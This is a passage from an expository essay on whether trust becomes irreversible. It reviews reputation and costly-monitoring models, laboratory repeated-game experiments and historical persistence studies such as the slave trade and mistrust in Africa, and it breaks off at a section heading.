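The two results are about different periods. Fudenberg and Levine's result is about the average payoff the chef expects on her first evening, which gives more weight to early payoffs. At δ = 0.99, the first 200 evenings make up 87% of the weight, so a reputation can be very profitable and still disappear later. A patient chef's early diners nearly always get a careful meal, even in equilibria where her late diners never do. She also needs more patience as her reputation falls, and eventually her δ is too low.

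### Partners who may have been replaced

Throughout, the chef keeps the same type for life, so diners can eventually finish learning about her. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something to renew uncertainty about a player's type, and they point to earlier models in which that type changes at random. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) takes up the same idea.

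Suppose there is a 2% chance each evening that a new chef has taken over without anyone noticing, and that half of all chefs are always careful. Even after a long run of terrible meals, diners must allow at least a 1% chance that tonight's chef is always careful, because the chef may be new. For the same reason, they can never be more than 99% sure that the chef is always careful. If strategic chefs are always careless, five good meals in a row raise this belief from 1% to above 90%, and four bad ones lower it from 99% to below 25%.

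A reputation can now matter forever, because diners always have more to learn and a strategic chef always has something to gain from their good opinion. But it matters only because it can still change, as the possibility of replacement keeps diners from ignoring bad meals, however good the record.

### When checking less pays

The diners automatically learn how every meal turned out, but in the evolutionary models of Han and colleagues and Perret and colleagues, checking whether a partner cooperated lowers a player's payoff. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first, then copies her partner's last move, so she checks in every round. A trusting cooperator starts in the same way. Once she has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, she keeps cooperating and checks only at random, by default in one round in four. If she catches a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat for good.

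Han and colleagues' standard case is a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 that lasts 50 rounds on average, where each check takes 0.25 points off the checker's score. Two tit-for-tat players each gain 50 points from cooperating and lose 12.5 to checks. Two trusting cooperators each lose about 3.7 to checks. In a population of 100, players using these two strategies compete with players who always cooperate, players who always defect, and exploiters who defect once their partner relaxes. Players tend to copy those who score higher.

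Trusting cooperators were the most common players when a check cost up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat became rare as the cost rose, and at high costs the population mostly defected. Adding the trusting strategies and their exploiters usually increased cooperation, even at costs so high that few players were trusting cooperators.

How much an exploiter can take depends on how often his partner still looks. For a game of exactly 50 rounds, 47 of them come after the partner starts to trust:

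| Partner checks | Cost of those checks if he cooperates | Average rounds before she catches an exploiter (or the game ends) | What the exploiter earns in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round in 4 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 1 round in 10 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 1 round in 25 | 0.5 | 21.3 | 43 |
| 1 round in 50 | 0.2 | 30.7 | 61 |

A partner who kept cooperating would earn 47 in those rounds. Exploiting a trusting player therefore earns more than cooperating once she checks less often than about one round in 29. Checking one round in 50 instead of one in 4 saves her less than 3, but it makes betrayal the better plan for anyone who knows how she behaves.

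Han and colleagues found the same trade-off in the whole population. Trusting cooperators did best when they checked at an intermediate rate. When they checked too rarely, tit-for-tat took over if each check reduced the checker's payoff only slightly, exploiters if the reduction was moderate, and players who always defect if it was large. When the reduction was small and the trusting players were very trusting, the population could end up with less cooperation than if nobody had used the trusting strategy.

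High stakes also favoured exploiters when relationships were short. In games of about 20 rounds with payoffs 1,000 times the standard ones, trusting cooperators almost disappeared. Exploiters gained a lot in the few rounds before their partners caught them, and too few rounds remained for honest players to make up the difference. Longer relationships let trust survive at higher stakes. The model is somewhat biased against trusting players, because its exploiters know exactly when their partners relax, while real exploiters would have to find out.

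Checking less has another advantage if players sometimes defect by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players retaliate many times after one mistake, whereas a trusting player doesn't retaliate for a mistake in a round she doesn't check. Perret and colleagues found that trusting cooperators remained fairly common even when 5% of moves were mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategies increased cooperation the most at error rates of 2% to 3%. In stag hunts, where a player would rather cooperate if the other does, these strategies increased cooperation only if mistakes were possible. Without mistakes, players who always cooperate do well there and lose no payoff to checking.

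These models cannot show how durable trust is, because the modellers assume that trusting players keep checking at a fixed rate and that lost trust never returns. Perret and colleagues expect that letting players rebuild trust could increase cooperation, but could also help exploiters who regain trust in order to abuse it again. Such exploiters would first have to cooperate for a long time, which limits what they can gain.

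### When nobody looks any more

A truster who chooses whether to check may stop checking completely. Suppose a buyer receives one delivery a day. A check costs her 1 and catches any fault in time. A missed fault costs her 100, but she never learns of it, perhaps because the loss is spread over many accounts and nobody traces it. She starts with the even prior from the earlier calculation and is short-sighted, so she checks only if it is worth it for today's delivery.

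After n clean checks, she puts the chance that the next delivery is faulty at 1/(n + 2). Skipping the check therefore costs her an expected

100/(n + 2).

After 98 clean checks this is exactly 1, so she is indifferent, and we assume she checks once more. After 99 it is 100/101, or about 0.99, and she stops.

From then on she sees no results, so her estimate stays at 1/101. If the supplier starts to send faulty goods half the time, she loses an average of 50 a day and still believes that about 1% of deliveries are faulty. As long as the costs stay the same, no later event in the model can end her trust. Her trust is irreversible in the strict sense, even though she follows Bayes' rule throughout and the model doesn't assume that she would ignore evidence.

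The buyer's trust is irreversible only because no evidence reaches her, and it is not especially strong. If she saw one fault, her estimate would rise to 2/102, the expected loss from skipping a check would be 1.96, and she would start checking again. Someone who had already made 10,000 clean checks would hardly react to the same fault.

She may also be wrong to stop checking. At a true fault rate of 2%, skipping a check costs 2 on average, so she ought to check every delivery. But her first 99 checks have a 13.5% chance of finding no faults, in which case she stops anyway. A supplier who intends to cheat her can get her to stop by sending 99 good deliveries first.

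Luck in the early checks can have permanent effects. For example, two buyers might use the same supplier, whose deliveries get much worse after day 150. One buyer has 99 clean checks and stops on day 99, so she never finds out. The other finds a single fault on day 50, so she needs 199 checks before her estimate is low enough for her to stop. She is still checking on day 151 and soon sees the change.

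A buyer who thinks ahead would keep checking for longer, because each check also helps her decide whether future checks are worth paying for. But if she believes that the fault rate never changes, and she gives future losses less weight than present ones, she will eventually stop too. After a long enough clean record, a single fault would no longer change what she does, and a run of faults long enough to change it would be too unlikely to justify the cost of checking.

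Fairly small changes to the assumptions make trust reversible. If the price of a check falls from 1 to 0.98, the buyer starts checking again, because her expected loss from skipping is 0.99. If one fault in ten comes to light without a check, she will learn of a fault after about 20 deliveries from a supplier who fails half the time. If she keeps checking one delivery in 100 at random, she will find that supplier's first fault after about 200. The firm that merges its coding agent's changes unread would be in the original buyer's position only if bugs never surfaced in any other way.

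Believing that the supplier might change is also enough to keep the buyer from giving up checks for good, just as the possibility of an unnoticed replacement kept diners attentive to the chef's record. Suppose she thinks that on any day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that he begins to fail half the time. Her estimate of the risk then rises while she isn't checking, and after about 20 unchecked deliveries it passes 1% and she checks again. The gaps between checks get longer as her record of clean checks grows, but they level off at about 1,000 deliveries.

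### Sudden collapse in a network

Trust can also depend on how many others trust the same party. da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet (2014), in *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies*, start from the 2008 financial crisis, when banks stopped lending to each other although no war or disaster had destroyed anything. The premium that banks charged each other over the interest on US Treasury bills reached 4.57% in October 2008, compared with a long-term average of 0.30%. The researchers take this as a sign that trust may swing from high to low within days or even minutes.

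In the simulation, each bank, firm or other member of a network has a level of perceived trustworthiness. This level combines a fixed value specific to the member, an amount that grows with the number and trustworthiness of its partners, and a penalty, representing panic, if its trustworthiness has just fallen. Two members are more likely to form and keep a link if average trustworthiness in the network is high, and less likely if their own levels are far apart.

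Over a wide range of settings, the result depended on the network's starting state. With 200 members and identical parameters, a network that began with no links stayed sparse and distrustful, while one that began with 90% of all possible links stayed dense and trusting. The researchers also gradually lowered every member's own value and then raised it again. On the model's scale, the dense network fell apart when the shift reached about −1 but re-formed only when the shift rose back to about 0, a pattern called hysteresis.

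Networks of up to about 100 members could also switch between the two states without any change in conditions. Trust built up gradually until a few links happened to break and others quickly followed. In larger networks these switches were extremely rare, and the starting point determined the outcome for as long as the simulations ran.

Much of this follows from the researchers' assumptions that trust creates links and that links create trust. Positive feedback of this kind often produces two stable states. In their mathematical approximation, if the feedback is strong and there is neither panic nor a preference for similar partners, only the dense, trusting state is stable. Enough of either makes the sparse state stable too, so the trap of low trust comes from including panic and that preference in the model. The role of network size is closer to a finding, because no equation specifies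 that small networks should collapse by chance and large ones should not. But the researchers did not fit the model to data on real lending, and they call it highly stylised.

Both states are reversible, even within the model. A large enough change in the members' trustworthiness moves the network from either one to the other.

### Ceilings and basins

Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, simulate how trust recovers between organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time. Trust, T, runs from 0 to 1. A second number, R, records the damage that past violations have done to the partner's reputation, and it also runs from 0 to 1. Each period produces a signal s between −1 and 1, which is positive if the partner does more than expected. With their typical settings, good behaviour raises trust by

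0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R),

while bad behaviour lowers it by 0.30 × |s| × T, or by more if one organisation depends heavily on the other. A violation also raises R by up to 0.6, and R then fades by 3% a period.

In Pant and Yu's equation, 1 − R affects only how fast trust recovers, although they call it a "trust ceiling" and describe it as a lasting limit on recovery. Even if R never faded, trust would still approach 1, only more slowly. Suppose trust is 0.8 when the worst possible violation happens between partners who do not depend on each other. Trust drops to 0.56 and R jumps to 0.6. If the partner then behaves as well as possible in every period, trust is back above 0.8 after 16 periods, compared with 8 if R had stayed at 0. After 35 periods it is about 0.95.

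Their own results are consistent with this. They ran the model with 78,125 combinations of settings and divided trust after 35 periods of sustained cooperation by its level before a severe violation. The ratio ranged from 0.79 to 1.17, with a median of 1.11. In at least three quarters of the combinations, trust ended up higher than before the violation. Pant and Yu nonetheless present the results as evidence of incomplete recovery. Elsewhere in their report, they give a maximum recovery of 54% after severe violations, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 111%.

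They also treat as robust a result that their choice of inputs guaranteed. In the model, trust falls about three times as fast as it grows, with a median ratio of 3.0 across all the combinations. This ratio is one input divided by another, and they tried rates of loss centred on 0.30 and rates of growth centred on 0.10. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real trust falls that much faster than it grows.

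Zhou and colleagues report "trust basins" in conversations between people and AI systems, but these basins are also part of their theory before they look at any data. One of their theorems holds that stable interactions move towards regions where "trust potential" is flat, which they define as basins. Flatness alone does not make a region hard to leave. A ball can rest at the top of a hill or the bottom of a valley, but it rolls back after a push only in the valley.

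In another of their theorems, "social cognitive energy", their measure of how unstable a relationship is, keeps falling during long-term interaction. A relationship that becomes less stable after a betrayal does not fit that theorem, so the theory assumes that trust persists, which a test would have to establish.

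## Laboratory experiments between people

According to game theory, cooperation and defection can often both be stable, so only observation can show which people choose and whether their choice lasts. In a typical experiment, students play a repeated game for money with an anonymous partner, then start new games with other partners under the same rules until the session ends. The experimenter controls the payoffs, the continuation probability δ and who plays whom.

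### First encounters and later games

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers on prisoner's dilemmas in which subjects saw every move their partner made. The pool has 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. From these data they estimated how often subjects cooperate in the first round of a game. With g = ℓ = 0.5, the estimates are:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
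|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

When the probability of another round (δ) is 0.105, a game lasts 1.1 rounds on average, and when it is 0.895, a game lasts 9.5. Subjects hardly responded to this difference in their first game, but by the fifteenth, their cooperation rates differed by 61 percentage points between the two settings. A subject's first move therefore reflects her prior expectations more than it predicts how she will play once she knows the game.

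This also explains why early researchers thought repetition mattered little. In a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, subjects played just one game at each δ, against a programmed opponent, and cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% over the same range of δ.

The estimates for later games rest on fewer people (1,030 by the fifteenth game) because many sessions ended earlier, so part of the change could come from differences between the longer and shorter experiments. But Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation was already rising at high δ and falling at low δ in the earliest games, before anyone had dropped out of the data.

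If early behaviour determined later behaviour, the rows of the table would look much more alike. However, subjects changed partners after every game, so the table shows how they approached strangers, not how much they trusted a particular person.

### How well the threshold predicts cooperation

A player benefits from starting to cooperate only if they believe the probability that their partner will cooperate is at least the threshold p*. For the payoffs in the table, p* is about 0.06 at δ = 0.895 and exactly 0.5 at δ = 0.5, while at δ = 0.105 no belief is high enough. As players gained experience, cooperation rose at δ = 0.895, stayed near 50% at δ = 0.5 and fell at δ = 0.105.

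The whole pool shows a similar pattern. By the fifteenth game, subjects cooperated in the first round 63% of the time when p* was at most 0.5 and 20% of the time when it was higher. Even where cooperation was an equilibrium, subjects cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games if p* was above 0.5.

Even when p* was below 0.5, its exact value still mattered a great deal. In the seventh game of two treatments with δ = 0.875, 86% of subjects cooperated in the first round when p* was 0.05, but only about a third did when p* was 0.35. By the fifteenth game, among treatments with p* below 0.5, a p* lower by 0.1 was associated with about 11 percentage points more cooperation.

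The gap between δ and the value of δ at which p* equals 0.5 also predicts cooperation. In the existing experiments, the two measures are so closely correlated (−0.92) that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which predicted cooperation better. Under both measures, people seem to respond to the risk of being the only one to cooperate.

### How one partner affects the next

Subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were almost always playing someone new. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5, although the length of each game was random. Subjects seem to generalise from one partner to the whole group.

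This could produce path dependence. Suppose two people start with beliefs just below p*. One happens to meet a cooperator, so her belief rises above the threshold and she begins to cooperate and to meet partners who respond in kind. The other meets a defector and never tries cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that subjects near the threshold could end up behaving very differently for this reason, but they estimate only the effect of one game on the next, which doesn't establish that the gap would last.

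A subject's own first choice was a stronger predictor. Subjects who cooperated in the first round of their first game were 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of later games, after adjusting for the payoffs, δ and their previous partner's choice. This is probably an example of the selection problem, with the same disposition producing both the first choice and the later ones.

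That disposition is hard to identify. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperating and altruism, risk aversion, patience, gender or training in economics. In one experiment they review, subjects' behaviour in a trust game did not predict their cooperation. When other researchers asked subjects why they cooperated, most said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run.

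If that is their motive, they should stop cooperating when it no longer benefits them. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Fréchette and Yuksel that tested this. Subjects first played under payoffs that could sustain joint cooperation, and then the experimenters changed the payoffs so that joint cooperation could no longer be an equilibrium. Cooperation quickly fell by a large amount.

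The pooled experiments don't test the hysteresis that theory predicts within a pair, because they all kept δ fixed while a pair played together.

### Starting small

Several of the models imply that it is better to start with low stakes. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested this with groups whose joint project succeeded only if every member chose to contribute. Some groups faced high stakes from the beginning. For others, the stakes started low and either jumped to the high level after a few periods or rose to it gradually. The experiment, which Nikolov (2015) registered under the same title, had 256 subjects at Renmin University of China in Beijing.

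Groups coordinated most successfully at high stakes if the stakes had risen gradually. Ye and colleagues assigned subjects to the three schedules at random, and all the groups ended up facing the same high stakes, so the difference must come from what happened earlier. This is good evidence of path dependence, at least within a session. Groups whose stakes started small and then jumped did less well, so starting small was not enough by itself. But the task was easier than a prisoner's dilemma in one respect, because a member who expected everyone else to contribute had no reason to hold back. Members therefore needed confidence in each other more than protection from exploiters.

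Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, studied a game with exploiters. In each round, a sender chooses no trust, low trust, medium trust or high trust. If she trusts the receiver at all, he either returns her trust or defaults. These are the payoffs in their baseline game, with the sender's first:

| Sender chooses | Receiver returns | Receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
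| Medium trust | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| High trust | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

If the sender does not trust the receiver, the sender gets 24 and the receiver gets 15. The game continues with a probability of 0.75, but the receiver's payoffs also shrink by a third each round, which makes him effectively less patient than the sender. A receiver who cares only about money will eventually default. In each session, one of the eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust, and the senders knew this.

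Kartal and colleagues compared this gradual game with an all-or-nothing version in which senders could choose only no trust or high trust. In the all-or-nothing game, a sender who never trusts earns 24 a round for an expected four rounds, or 96. If she starts with high trust and stops after a default, she can expect to earn 224 from a receiver who always returns it. If the receiver defaults at once, she earns nothing in the first round and an expected 72 afterwards. Trusting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a trustworthy receiver is at least 24/152, or about 16%. The computer accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that chance, so fewer than 4% of the human receivers need to be trustworthy.

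The experiment had four pairs of games and 684 subjects in Vienna and Konstanz. One variation raised the sender's loss from a default, and another lowered her gain when the receiver returned her trust. The last combined the lower gain with three more computers, which always defaulted. In that variation, about 42% of the human receivers had to be trustworthy for high trust to be worth the risk.

Kartal and colleagues scored the payoffs on a scale where 0 means no trust in any round and 1 means that the sender always chose high trust and the receiver always returned it:

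| Game | Joint score, gradual | Joint score, all-or-nothing | Sender's score, gradual | Sender's score, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Larger loss from default | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Smaller gain from trust | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Smaller gain, more defaulters | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.14 |

The option to start small significantly lowered joint payoffs in the baseline game and significantly raised them in the game with the most defaulters. The differences in the two games between these were not significant. When the risk was high, most senders in the all-or-nothing game refused to trust anyone, so small steps made cooperation possible. Most senders would have trusted anyway when the risk was low, so small steps only delayed the larger gains.

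But joint payoffs are a questionable guide for someone deciding whether to trust. In the first round of the baseline game, the pair earns 80 in total when the receiver betrays high trust, but only 54 when he honours low trust. The joint score therefore counts many betrayals as successes. Senders themselves did not earn significantly less in any of the gradual games, and some evidence suggests they earned more in the riskiest one.

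The receivers' behaviour also supports the theoretical point that good conduct at low stakes is weak evidence of good conduct at high stakes. In the first round of the baseline gradual game, human receivers reciprocated low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%.

### Cooperation near a known end

In theory, players who know which round is the last and reason backwards from it should defect from the start. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) examines how far people follow this reasoning. It reanalyses five earlier experiments and adds a new one at New York University, in which most subjects played 30 games, each with a different randomly chosen partner.

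Games lasted either four or eight rounds, and the temptation to defect was either low (g = 1, ℓ = 1.42) or high (g = 3, ℓ = 2.83). The formula for p* also applies to these games if the known number of rounds replaces the expected length 1/(1 − δ).

| Game | p* | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
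| High temptation, 4 rounds | 1 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| High temptation, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Low temptation, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Low temptation, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that gave two of the games the same p*, although one game is twice as long as the other. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. If people cooperated in long games only because they could not reason backwards through so many rounds, the longer game should have produced more cooperation.

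The low-temptation game with eight rounds is the most informative about trust. In later games, nearly nine in ten subjects began by cooperating, but almost none cooperated in the last round. Several rounds of good behaviour from a partner did not keep them cooperating once no future rounds remained. Subjects also learned to expect this, and the round in which cooperation most often broke down came one round earlier for every ten games they played. Someone who expects her partner to defect in round 7 does best to defect in round 6, and her next partners may learn from that.

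Cooperation unravelled slowly. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each subject learned and then simulated many more games. After 1,000 games of this kind, more than 80% of simulated players still cooperated in the first round, but only about 20% did in the fourth and 1% in the eighth. In the other three kinds of game, cooperation soon fell below 10%. When the researchers gave the simulated players from the low-temptation game the high-temptation payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. These players kept their original beliefs and ways of learning, so the difference came mainly from the payoffs.

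The simulation assumes that people keep learning as they did during a single session, so it is better evidence about the direction of change than about how much cooperation would remain after 1,000 games.

### What people do after a breach

A person whose trust was irreversible would always cooperate, whatever her partner did. Few people use this strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette collected estimates of the strategies that subjects used in 17 treatments without a known end. In 16 of them, at most 8% of subjects always cooperated. In the other, 24% did, in a game with little temptation to defect and a 0.875 probability of another round (δ). Embrey and colleagues found nobody who always cooperated in their experiment. Even their most cooperative subject defected at least 15 times in the last ten games.

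Most subjects in the 17 treatments used one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Unlike grim trigger, tit-for-tat allows players to resume cooperation after a breach.

Estimates of how many people are forgiving vary widely. In one study, with δ = 0.75 and very little temptation to defect, subjects stated their strategies in advance, and 35% chose grim trigger while 30% chose tit-for-tat. In another study with the same payoffs and δ, researchers inferred the strategies from subjects' moves and estimated that 2% used grim trigger and 55% used tit-for-tat. Inferring strategies from moves is difficult because the two look identical until someone defects. Pairs who always cooperate give no evidence of how either player would react to a defection.

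People are also more likely to try to restart cooperation when they have time to benefit from it. In the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, subjects could follow a simple pattern of cooperating until a certain round, or until their partner defected if that came first, and then defecting for good. In the first game, 40% of subjects' move sequences departed from this pattern, compared with 15% in the last game. Subjects had largely learned not to resume cooperation after a defection when they knew the end was approaching.

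Deception seems to make a breach harder to repair. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) compared untrustworthy behaviour alone with the same behaviour combined with deception. Without deception, trust recovered after the partner had behaved well for a while. With deception, it never fully recovered, even if the partner also apologised and promised to change. A promise sped up recovery, but less so after deception. One plausible reason is that a lie makes people doubt the promise as well as the person's behaviour.

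"Never" here means within one laboratory session. Trust may have been lost permanently, or it may have needed more time to recover than the experiment allowed. Either way, the damage to trust persisted, which is different from early cooperation making later trust secure.

### When the situation changes unexpectedly

Partners can also fall out even when neither has cheated, because they disagree about what their arrangement requires in new circumstances. In *Building an Equilibrium*, Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) studied this in relational contracts, which are informal agreements that both sides keep because they value the future of the relationship. They paired 242 students as buyers and sellers and kept the pairs together for the whole session. Each pair had 15 minutes to chat and write a non-binding agreement, knowing that the game would change after five rounds but not how.

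In each round, the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10 and the buyer chose a price at the same time. After five rounds, every level of quality doubled in value to the buyer. In about a third of the later rounds, she could also buy the best quality cheaply elsewhere and leave the seller to bear his costs.

Suppose a buyer and seller agreed to trade the best quality, which costs the seller 40, at a price of 70. When that quality is worth 100 to the buyer, each earns 30. If its value rises to 200, the same price gives the buyer 130 and the seller still 30. If they had instead agreed to split the gains equally, the price should rise to 120. Gibbons and colleagues call an agreement that states only numbers a rule, and one that gives general guidance a principle.

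Without prompting, 18 of 60 pairs agreed on a principle and 41 only on a rule. Both groups earned similar amounts from cooperating in the five rounds before the change. Over the 12 rounds after it, pairs with a principle earned an average of 1,752 points out of a possible 1,920, while pairs with only a rule earned 1,348.

Just before the change, Gibbons and colleagues asked both partners what their agreement would require in several new situations. Pairs with a principle were no more likely to give matching answers, so the reason was not that principles were clearer. But they were more often willing to do what they believed the agreement required. Perhaps people who expect to honour an agreement are also the ones who discuss principles, in which case the principle itself might have had little effect.

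Gibbons and colleagues gave another 61 pairs a hint to think about general principles. Many more of these pairs stated a principle, and more chose the best quality immediately after the change. However, some buyers paid less than their sellers expected, which led to conflict, and pairs given the hint earned no more in the long run than pairs without it. A stated principle seems to help only if the buyer and seller take it to mean the same price.

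### An hour of play for small sums

Even a short experiment can refute the claim that cooperation always makes trust irreversible. Many subjects have provided counterexamples by cooperating for several rounds and then defecting as the end approached. Experimenters can also randomly assign people to different starting conditions, as Ye and colleagues did, while historians and managers rarely can.

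The length of a session can change the conclusion, however. In the low-temptation game with eight rounds, Embrey and colleagues observed cooperation in 48% of all moves in the first game, 61% in the eighth and 52% in the thirtieth. If they had stopped after eight games, they would have reported that experience makes people more cooperative.

The relationships are also very short. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pool, games lasted about three rounds on average and 69 at most. Sessions in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues took about an hour and a half, and subjects earned between $12 and $35. In most of those sessions, a player in the low-temptation game who cooperated while her partner defected earned about 9 cents less than if both had cooperated. Someone who gives up on a stranger over 9 cents might forgive a business partner of twenty years, or might react far more strongly to a betrayal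 that costs her a house. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

These experiments also measure cooperation much better than trust. In nearly all of them, the computer showed both players every move after each round at no cost, so nobody could show trust by checking less. An experiment on lasting trust would have to make looking at the partner's moves optional and costly, and test whether subjects who had stopped looking started again after a breach.

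## Evidence from firms, states and long history

Historical records cover far longer periods than laboratory experiments, and the stakes can be as high as a person's freedom. But selection effects are harder to rule out, because nobody randomly assigned towns or ethnic groups to good or bad beginnings.

### Distrust a century after the slave trade

The slave trade gave many Africans good reason to distrust even people close to them. In the 1840s, the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) tests whether the descendants of the most heavily raided groups are less trusting today.

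They estimated how many people traders shipped as slaves from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900, relative to the area of the group's land. They then matched these figures to a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups in 17 African countries, who rated their trust in their neighbours from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). Among otherwise similar people in the same country, one additional unit of exposure on a logarithmic scale (roughly a standard deviation) went with 0.16 points less trust. Greater exposure also went with lower trust in relatives, the local council and other ethnic groups.

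We can infer little from this about any one person. Apart from differences between countries, everything Nunn and Wantchekon measured explains 5.4% of the variation in trust in neighbours. The slave trade accounts for at most about a quarter of that, or roughly 1% of the total variation.

Groups that were less trusting to begin with might have supplied more slaves. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, where traders bought the slaves. In Africa, people whose ancestors lived nearer the coast are less trusting today, but samples from Asia and Europe show no significant relationship between trust and distance from the coast.

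Nunn and Wantchekon also looked at whether distrust moves with people. About 45% of respondents lived outside their ancestors' homeland. Among them, each unit of their own ethnic group's exposure to the slave trade lowered trust in neighbours by 0.18, while each unit of exposure in the place where they now lived lowered it by only 0.05. Much of the distrust therefore seems to pass from parents to children. Some may also be a fair response to present conditions, since the effect on trust in the local council fell by almost half once they adjusted for how well people thought their councillors behaved.

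Nunn and Wantchekon leave open whether the distrust is permanent. They suggest that low trust and weak institutions may sustain each other indefinitely, or that the effects of a trade that lasted over 400 years may not have worn off yet. They cite research that found East Germans favoured government intervention more than West Germans did after reunification, but the gap was closing fast enough to vanish in 20 to 40 years.

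A single survey cannot show whether the African gap is also closing, but if it is, it must be closing slowly. If the effect had halved every 25 years to reach 0.16 in 2005, it would have been about 2.5 a century earlier, nearly the whole width of the scale. If it had halved every 50 years, it would have been about 0.6, which is more believable.

### Free cities and a vanished empire

Evidence from medieval Italy bears more directly on the claim that early cooperation produces later trust. As imperial power in the north weakened, residents of some towns swore to help each other and solve common problems, and their towns became self-governing communes. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2016), in *Long-Term Persistence*, compared about 75 former communes with more than 5,000 other towns in northern and central Italy. The former communes have about two more nonprofit organisations per 1,000 residents,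 against an average of 6.4. They are also more likely to have an organ donation organisation, and their pupils cheat less in a national mathematics test.

The towns that became communes might already have been unusual. A town with a bishop before the year 1000 could organise itself more easily, so Guiso and colleagues checked whether bishops alone could explain the difference. In the south, where Norman kings prevented free cities from forming, towns with early bishops have no more civic life today than others. Northern towns that first received a bishop after 1400 also have no more than others. An early bishop predicts more civic life today only where having one helped a town become free.

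None of the three is a direct measure of trust, however. The explanation Guiso and colleagues propose isn't quite about trust either. They found that eighth-graders in former communes were more inclined to believe that their own efforts make a difference. People with that belief may join associations without expecting more of their neighbours than people elsewhere do.

The Habsburg Empire collapsed in 1918, and its old border now runs through several Eastern European countries. In *The empire is dead, long live the empire!* (2016), Becker, Boeckh and colleagues compared people living close to either side of that border, who have shared formal institutions for about a century. Those on the Habsburg side trust the courts and police more and report less corruption in them. The researchers also tested false borders to check that the difference was specific to the real one.

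Lower corruption changes what this result means for trust. If judges on the Habsburg side still take fewer bribes, people there have a current reason to trust them. In that case, the conduct of the courts has lasted, and trust would presumably fall if the judges became corrupt.

### Could the pattern be an accident of geography?

Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, crops, religion and much else, which makes it easy to find false links between past and present. Suppose a researcher surveys 100 villages in ten valleys, and all the villages in a valley give the same answer. If she calculates her standard error as though she had 100 independent observations, when she has only ten, it will be too small by a factor of about 3.2. A t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 4 would look decisive, but the correct value would be about 1.3, which could easily be due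 to chance.

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated the problem by generating pairs of meaningless variables that varied smoothly across the map, as real data do. When he used one to predict the other, a fifth of the t-statistics were above 3.8 or below -3.8, which should happen about twice in 10,000 tries. With this kind of noise, a result would need a t-statistic of about 6 to pass the usual 5% test.

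In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly added simple controls for broad geographical trends to 25 published studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. The 25 studies, listed in Kelly's slides for the paper, include the one on mistrust in Africa but not those on Italian communes and the Habsburg border.

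Nunn and Wantchekon had anticipated part of the objection. Their estimate for trust in neighbours has a t-statistic of about 4.7, and it stays there when they use the econometrician Timothy Conley's method, which allows for similarity between places up to five degrees (about 550 kilometres) apart. Kelly replies that researchers have had no good way of choosing that distance from the data. Conley has since joined the critics. In a further paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), he and Kelly propose replacing the historical event with artificial spatial noise. If the noise predicts the modern outcome about as well as the event does, the original result is weak evidence.

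However, slave traders worked inland from the coast, so the harm they did would follow a geographical trend, and controlling for such trends may remove part of a real effect. A result that loses significance may also reflect a real effect that is hard to measure with 185 ethnic groups. Comparing people on two sides of a border is less affected by continent-wide trends, although a border study depends on a limited number of places.

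*Persistence a critical review* (2023), which covers both the African and the Italian study, separates three questions: whether historical differences persist, whether historical data can identify their causes, and whether culture transmits the differences. Kelly's criticism mostly concerns the second. People in some African regions may well be less trusting than people in others even if the slave trade did not make them so. But the claim that early events settle later trust requires evidence of what caused the differences, and for Africa that evidence is now much weaker than it looked in 2011.

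### Why old business relationships look sturdy

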